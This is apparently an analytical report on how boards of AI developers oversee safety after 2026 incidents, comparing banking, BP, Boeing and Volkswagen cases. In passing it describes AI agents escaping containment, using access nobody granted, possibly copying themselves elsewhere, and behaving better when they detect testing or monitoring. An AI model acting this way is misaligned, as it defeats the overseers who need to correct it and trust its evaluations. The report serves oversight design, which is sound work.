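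Beaumont's account doesn't show that the committee had any part in it. The researchers may have persuaded their managers directly, which would be a good sign for OpenAI's safety culture but wouldn't be evidence that board oversight had an effect.

### Who ordered the changes?

For most of the changes at OpenAI, the public knows who announced them but not who decided on them.

| Change in 2026 | Who announced or explained it | The committee's known role |
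|---|---|---|
| Tighter controls on research systems (July) | The company | Received regular briefings |
| Two-week pause in some training (August) | The company and its chief scientist | None known |
| Clearer rules on who can stop or restart a run (August) | The company | General oversight |
| Pause in training and testing (September) | The company | None known |
| Delay of GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Head of safety systems | None known |
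| Safety documents before training continues (September) | The company | Can read the documents |
| Outside assessors with deeper access (November) | Chief executive and the company | None known |

The committee may have pressed for all of these in private, but OpenAI would have had good reason to say so. In July, when critics were demanding answers, the company pointed out that the committee was overseeing its review. A pause ordered by independent directors would have been even more reassuring. OpenAI didn't mention the directors when it announced the August pause, which is modest evidence that management made the decision itself.

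The containment failure on September 20 is a much simpler explanation for the September pause than Paul Christiano's joining the committee 11 days before the pause began. Management also had many other reasons to act that summer, including state investigations, angry customers and a planned stock-market listing. An attack on another company would probably have led to big changes at OpenAI even without a safety committee.

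The new rules also change little for the directors. In its technical report, OpenAI promised to define how serious an incident must be before staff escalate it, which teams must respond, and who can stop work or approve a restart. These were the right things to fix, since all three had gone wrong between May and July. But the plan doesn't specify when someone must tell the committee, or require its consent to restart work after a serious incident. If the same thing happened again, the directors might still hear about it only after the managers had dealt with it.

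Some changes may have weakened oversight. In August, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, mentions concerns that this would dilute oversight. Spreading the work across the company might instead bring safety staff closer to the models. Either way, a board committee that relies on managers for information should care about such a change, because it may lose the one team whose job was to assess the risks as a whole.

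Altman had also promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but OpenAI's pilot programme for outside assessments appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Some limits are reasonable, because the assessors could otherwise see the company's most valuable secrets. The committee could settle whether the limits go too far by asking the assessors privately what they weren't allowed to see.

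### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The company also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

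The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A developer that lets outsiders examine its systems needs rules about confidential information, and the people whose job is to talk to those outsiders are the most likely to break those rules, accidentally or deliberately. Outsiders can't judge how serious the breaches were without seeing the investigation's findings. OpenAI has continued to work with METR, which it named as one of its embedded assessors in November, so it evidently still allows outside scrutiny.

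The effect on other employees may matter more than who was right. The team that noticed the message board in May had to decide whether to raise concerns about it. Someone in the same position today might delay because they worry about whom they are allowed to tell. OpenAI could reduce that worry by explaining clearly what safety staff may tell outside evaluators.

It isn't publicly known whether the Safety and Security Committee reviewed the firings. It had good reason to, because managers had removed three people who knew a lot about the weaknesses of the company's safeguards, and directors depend on such people to find out what managers leave out. If the committee had examined the evidence and agreed with the decision, saying so would have reassured the remaining staff. If it learned of the firings from the news, that would suggest its access to other information is also poor.

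### The incidents at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic and Meta also had incidents, which became public within weeks of OpenAI's. Two of the companies affected by Anthropic's incidents didn't know that a Claude model had been in their systems until Anthropic told them. Not For Private Gain attributes both developers' incidents to an outside contractor's mistakes in setting up the tests. It considers them less serious than OpenAI's, where many agents worked together and the problem spread into training.

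Anthropic reacted by moving about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, according to Beijing Business Today. It also froze the setup of some training environments and paused training it didn't consider essential. Moving that many engineers off products is a sacrifice for a company preparing to go public.

The directors and trustees very probably knew about the incidents by August, because Anthropic must send them its risk reports and that month's report cited the incidents. They would have learned of the incidents only after they happened, and what they did in response is unknown. The search of old transcripts that uncovered the incidents began after OpenAI's disclosure, and there is no sign that a director or trustee had asked for one earlier.

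The public knows even less about Meta, where it is unclear who first learned of the incident, who decided how to respond, and whether the board discussed it. Under Meta's safety framework, its Chief AI Officer could have handled the whole matter.

### Anthropic's pause on general releases

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company had been listed on the stock market for 11 days, and its new shareholders had presumably hoped it would release more products.

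The pause seems to be a clear case of a developer putting caution ahead of revenue, although Anthropic had dropped most of its promise to pause nine months earlier. But it covers only general releases, so it doesn't by itself prevent Anthropic from training stronger models, using them internally or giving them to selected customers. If the main danger is a misaligned model at work inside the company, the pause does little beyond letting engineers work on safeguards instead of preparing a launch.

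Under Anthropic's rules, management could have made this decision alone or the directors could have ordered it, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust could only have urged it. Amodei runs the company and sits on its board, so even he might find it hard to say whether management or the board made the decision.

Most likely, management decided on the pause and the board went along. Amodei had been publicly calling for a slower pace since at least September, and he announced the pause himself. If so, the pause is good evidence of Amodei's views but very little evidence about the directors. He could presumably also end it without asking them, at a time when competitors are releasing new models and shareholders are watching the share price. The board could prevent that by voting to bar general releases until it has seen evidence that the new safeguards work.

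## What do banking, oil and aviation show about board oversight of technical risk?

The AI incidents of 2026 are too few and too poorly documented to settle whether board oversight makes companies safer. Banks are a better sample because there are hundreds of them, the listed American ones describe their boards in public filings, and the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 tested them all at once. Investigations of oil and aviation accidents cover fewer companies but are much more thorough, and outside experts usually find out why a refinery exploded or an airliner broke up.

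### Did banks with stronger risk functions do better?

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 large American banking groups, which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. They scored the strength and independence of each bank's risk function every year. Four of the score's six components concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two are whether any independent member of the board's risk committee had worked in finance, and whether the committee met more often than average. Pay serves as a rough measure of the officer's power, since a bank can appoint a risk officer to satisfy its supervisors and then ignore the officer.

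The study's main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year (12 or 13 days). Tail risk averaged 4.7%. Between 1995 and 2010, a score one standard deviation higher (a sizeable but not extreme difference) was associated with 5.4% lower tail risk the next year. The figure was 13.2% when each bank was compared with itself at other times. These are reductions relative to the 4.7% average, so the average loss on a bad day would be about 4.4% or 4.1%. Either reduction is useful, but neither is large enough to make a reckless bank safe.

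Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, compared banks by whom their risk officer reported to. They collected data on 372 American banks and found details of the reporting line for 85. Shares in those 85 banks lost 26% on average between July 2007 and December 2008. After adjusting for size, capital and other differences, banks whose risk officer reported to the board returned 24 to 33 percentage points more than the rest, while those whose officer reported to the chief executive returned 28 to 37 points less.

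Such large effects deserve some suspicion because only seven of the 85 banks had a risk officer who reported to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive. One or two unusual banks could have changed the result substantially. The bank evidence for having an AI developer's risk officer report directly to the board is therefore weaker than the percentages suggest.

The same study has an odd result about risk committees. In one version of the calculation, having a committee went with a return 30.7 points lower, but each meeting the committee held in 2006 went with a return 4.8 points higher. The two cancel out at

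30.7 ÷ 4.8 ≈ 6.4 meetings a year

Below a certain number of meetings a year, a bank with a committee did worse than a similar bank without one. The average committee met about four times a year. The likely reason is that some banks set up a committee mainly for appearances and then rarely convened it. Quarterly meetings probably do no harm in themselves.

### Boards that gave shareholders what they wanted

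*Banks and the Global Credit Crisis* (Beltratti and Stulz, 2012) found that large banks with more "shareholder-friendly" boards, which most people would have called well governed, generally did worse in the crisis. According to Todesco's *Good Governance Was Not a Blessing During the Credit Crisis*, they studied 164 banks in 32 countries and judged boards on attributes such as independence, committee make-up, size and transparency.

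The banks that did worst in the financial crisis had been popular with investors. Shares in the worst-performing quarter of banks lost 85% on average, after gaining 39% in 2006. Shares in the best-performing quarter lost only 15%, after gaining 26% in 2006. The published paper, *The Credit Crisis around the Globe* (2012), adds that banks with shareholder-friendly boards were no less risky than other banks before the crisis.

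One explanation is that these boards did their job of making managers serve shareholders, which included taking the risks that shareholders liked. Before 2007, shareholders liked mortgage securities. Good oversight therefore helps the public only if directors have a reason to care about harm to the public. OpenAI's rule that directors may consider only the mission on safety questions is an attempt to give its directors such a reason.

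Expertise on the board has a similarly mixed record. Hau and Thum (2024), in *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, recall their earlier finding that German banks with more competent supervisory boards lost less in the financial crisis. But Aebi and colleagues found that American banks with more directors from finance tended, if anything, to do worse, and they cite other research finding that such boards had taken more risk before the crisis. An expert can use the same knowledge to question a risk or to feel comfortable with it. The case for putting AI researchers on a developer's board still stands, but this is a reason to ask about their views on the danger as well as their expertise.

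### What happened when the law required a committee

All these results are correlations, and a bank's culture could explain many of them. A cautious bank may both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, in which case its caution explains both. Ellul and Yerramilli looked for signs of this in the Russian financial crisis of 1998. If banks learned from experience, those with the worst losses that year should have strengthened their risk functions the most. They didn't, which suggests that risk functions partly reflect fairly fixed habits. The bias can also work in the opposite direction, since a bank that plans to take big risks has more need of a strong risk officer, and that would hide some of the officer's effect. Ellul and Yerramilli concluded from further tests that changing attitudes to risk couldn't explain their whole result.

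A change in the law allowed a cleaner test. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed American banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. Some banks already complied, while others had to change. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, used data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015 to compare the two groups:

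effect = (change in risk at banks the law forced to change) − (change in risk at banks that already complied)

If risk fell by a third both at banks that added a committee and at banks that did not, the formula gives zero, because the drop did not depend on the committee. The study also compared banks just above the size limits with banks just below them. Risk fell after the law passed, but neither the committees nor the risk officers seem to have caused the drop. There was weak evidence that appointing a risk officer raised risk.

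The newest study, *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026), found no fall in risk at banks that the law had forced to set up a risk committee. Banks that had chosen to have one had lower risk on some measures, especially if the members had more risk-management experience. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues note that a committee can be useful without reducing risk, because a board that trusts its figures may knowingly decide to take more risk.

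They also interviewed the chairs of these committees and concluded that the committees do monitor managers. The chairs typically spoke to the risk officer without going through the chief executive, but the committees spent about half of their meeting time on regulatory matters. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5, the chairs gave an average answer of 1.7 when asked how often the committee disagreed with management about risk policy. That could mean that managers brought sensible proposals, or that the committees didn't push very hard. Chairs are also unlikely to say that their own committee simply approves whatever managers propose.

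This is discouraging for the White House accord, which will give some developers a board committee they hadn't chosen. What the committee does may matter more than whether it exists. *Risk governance*, another study of American banks, found that setting risk limits at board level was associated with significantly better performance. An AI developer's board would be doing something similar if it set a risk tolerance.

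### Silicon Valley Bank

*Is Deference to Risk Committees Hazardous?* (Today's General Counsel, 2023) notes that three American banks that collapsed in 2023 (Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic) all had separate risk committees. It reports the blogger Richard Cassin's theory that the other directors probably defer to such a committee and stop worrying about risk themselves.

Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. Rates rose quickly in 2022. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew about $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

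The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank, published a review of the failure that April. The review found that managers had not given the directors adequate information about the bank's risks, and that the directors had not held managers to account. The bank had no chief risk officer from April 2022 until around the end of the year, while its main risk was growing fastest. Its risk committee still met 18 times in 2022, according to the bank's annual filing, so counting meetings would not have revealed these problems.

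The bank's own model also showed that it was breaching its limit on interest-rate risk. In April 2022, managers changed the model's assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits in the bank, and the measured risk fell even though the bank still owned the same bonds. A risk committee that checked only whether the figure was within the limit would have been reassured. If changes to the model had needed the committee's approval, the managers would have had to explain why they wanted this one.

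### Texas City and Deepwater Horizon

In March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a tower used in making petrol. They overfilled it, partly because a faulty instrument showed the level falling when it was rising. Flammable liquid escaped and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180.

BP set up an independent panel, chaired by the former US secretary of state James Baker, which reported in 2007. The panel distinguished personal safety, which concerns accidents such as falls and vehicle crashes, from process safety, which concerns leaks, fires and explosions. BP had mainly used injury rates to judge both, but they were a poor guide to the chance of an explosion, because better handrails can reduce injuries while a corroded pipe or a broken alarm goes unrepaired. The directors had monitored process safety using what managers presented to them, and the panel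 found that BP's safety systems worked much less well than the company thought.

The panel told BP to track process safety directly, including early signs of trouble such as overdue inspections, and to have an independent monitor report to the board for at least five years. BP appointed one of the panel's members as the monitor and introduced a new company-wide system for managing its operations. But in October 2009 the federal workplace safety regulator proposed $87 million in fines, mostly because it believed BP had not fixed hazards it had agreed to fix after the explosion. BP disputed this and later paid $50.6 million to settle the larger part of the proposed fines.

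In April 2010, six months after those fines, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven people died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. On the day of the blowout, managers from BP and from Transocean, the rig's owner, had been on board to mark seven years without an injury serious enough to keep someone off work. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, later concluded that BP had not applied the lesson of Texas City to its offshore drilling.

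The Baker panel was asked to examine BP's five American refineries, and its recommendations may well have made them safer; one offshore blowout can't show otherwise. But the blowout does show how narrowly a company can apply a lesson, even one that clearly applies beyond refineries, such as that injury rates don't predict explosions. OpenAI's directors could make a similar mistake if they asked only whether the company had secured its hacking tests.

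After the blowout, BP created a central safety unit with the power to intervene in any of its operations. It also appointed Frank Bowman to its board. Bowman was a retired admiral who had run the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme and served on the Baker panel. BP could have made both of these sensible changes in 2007.

### What Boeing's safety committee could and couldn't do

Boeing's board created its Aerospace Safety Committee in August 2019, five months after the second 737 MAX crash. The company later appointed a chief aerospace safety officer and encouraged employees to report concerns. These measures were a serious effort by the standards of the bank studies, and they later helped persuade a Delaware judge that the directors had done their duty.

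In February 2024, an expert panel set up by the aviation regulator on Congress's orders found that Boeing's senior managers and the rest of its workforce saw the company's safety culture very differently. Some employees were confused about how to report a problem, and some doubted that they could do so without reprisals. The board received regular reports on employees' concerns throughout this period, but those reports could include only the concerns that employees had been willing to raise.

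The door plug had blown off the Alaska Airlines jet the month before. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the aircraft had left the factory without the four bolts that should have held the plug in place. Workers had opened the plug so that others could repair rivets, but nobody had recorded the job, so no inspector knew to check it. In 2025 the investigators blamed Boeing for failing to train, guide and supervise its factory workers adequately. They also faulted the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for missing repeated problems with the same kind of paperwork.

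A committee can require managers to report every known defect within a day, but this defect wasn't in the records. The committee may have prevented other accidents, though nobody can count those. Any body at the top of a large company has the same limits, and the remedy is to send people to find out what the records leave out. An auditor who compared the work done on ten randomly chosen aircraft with the paperwork might have found the problem years earlier.

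### Information that managers don't control

At Silicon Valley Bank and BP, directors got their understanding of the risk from managers, and it was wrong. At Boeing, some bad news never reached even the managers. Directors of AI developers face the same difficulty, and AI agents may also help write the reports to the board.

AI developers have one advantage over Boeing, which is that a computer can record everything an agent does, whereas a factory relies on a busy worker to fill in a form. A board's own staff could therefore read a random sample of original transcripts every quarter instead of a summary. If they found no problems in 200 transcripts, the board could be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that fewer than 1.5% of runs had one. The sample would reveal a common fault that managers had stopped mentioning, but it would almost certainly miss a rare and dangerous one. This check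 also works only if the logs are complete.

### Authority to stop work

Any worker on the Deepwater Horizon could stop a job they thought unsafe. Nobody stopped the decisive job, because the crew had misread a pressure test and convinced themselves that the well was sealed. The authority to stop work does little good when workers are sure the work is safe, which is a good reason for the rule OpenAI adopted in August, under which staff should pause unless they can quickly show that an alert is false.

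The most effective restraint in any of these cases came from outside the company. After the door plug accident, the FAA capped Boeing's 737 production at 38 a month until October 2025. Boeing badly wanted to build more, so it had a strong reason to satisfy the inspectors. No American regulator has a comparable, established power over how fast an AI developer trains its next model.

Stopping is physically easier for an AI developer than for a refinery. Restarting a refinery is dangerous, as Texas City showed, but engineers can halt a training run and resume it later from a saved copy. The cost of pausing is almost entirely commercial, so a director who is told that a pause is impossible should ask whether that means it would be expensive. However, it may be impossible to stop a model that has already copied itself elsewhere.

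### Choosing what to measure

Each of these companies had a reassuring figure or record, and an AI developer could easily produce its own version of it.

| Company | What looked reassuring | What it left out | A possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank | Interest-rate risk back within its limit | Managers had changed the model | A model passes a test after staff revise the scoring |
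| BP, Texas City | Injury rates | Faulty instruments and overdue repairs | A chatbot rarely gives users harmful answers, while agents inside the company hold access they don't need |
| BP and Transocean, Deepwater Horizon | Seven years without a serious injury | Whether the well was sealed | A year without a known escape |
| Boeing | Regular reports on defects and concerns | Work that nobody had recorded | Few alerts, from monitors that don't cover every system |

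The third row is the most tempting, because a clean record feels like evidence. Suppose that one refinery has a 1% chance of a major explosion each year and another has a 5% chance. The chance that each gets through ten years without one is:

0.99^10 ≈ 90%

0.95^10 ≈ 60%

The second refinery is five times as dangerous as the first, but it will probably also have a perfect record after ten years, so a director can learn very little from that record about which of the two the company owns. An AI developer doesn't even have a ten-year record for any one model, since it replaces its models every few months and the next one may behave differently.

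Oil companies track smaller failures that could have led to a large one, such as leaks and alarms that didn't sound. An AI developer can similarly track how often agents use access nobody gave them, how often someone switches off a monitor, and how long staff take to stop a run. Engineers know how a leak becomes an explosion because they understand the chemistry and have investigated many explosions. But nobody has investigated a catastrophic loss of control, so a board can't be sure that these are the right things to track. It should still prefer these measures to a clean record, and review the list after every incident.

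### Inspecting a system that may notice the inspector

Outside inspection was of limited help in these cases. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, it had 31 unresolved criticisms from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The supervisors had identified weaknesses in its board, risk management and internal audit ten months before the failure, but had not forced the bank to fix them. An AI evaluator could also write an excellent report without getting the problems fixed, and could have less power to intervene than a bank supervisor.

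An AI model may behave better during a test because it detects that it is being tested, a problem that bank examiners and refinery inspectors mostly don't have. Managers may tidy up before an inspection, but a corroded pipe is just as corroded when the inspector looks at it.

The closest older case is Volkswagen, which installed software in about 11 million diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution during them. The cars passed for years, until researchers measured their exhaust on ordinary roads. That is a good reason to monitor AI models in real use and compare the results with their tests. Volkswagen's engineers had written the software, so investigators could eventually find the instructions and the people responsible. But a model could learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it, and researchers can't yet reliably detect this by examining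 the model itself. Monitoring real use is also an imperfect check, since a capable model might detect signs of monitoring and behave as it does in tests.

AI developers can at least run tests that would be impossible or too dangerous in other industries. An oil company can't repeatedly blow up a refinery to see which alarms work, but an AI developer can put a copy of a model into the same staged situation 10,000 times, changing one detail at a time. For example, staff can vary how obviously artificial the situation looks and see whether the model behaves differently.

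Aviation also studies near misses, because it has few accidents to learn from. Since 1976, pilots, controllers and mechanics in the United States have been able to report them in confidence to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons, so airlines can learn from each other's near misses. Anthropic began its own search for incidents only after OpenAI had disclosed one, which suggests how useful such a system could be to AI developers. A board doesn't have to wait for the government to build one. It could require its company to send rivals an account of every serious near miss within a month, leaving out only the details that would help an attacker.
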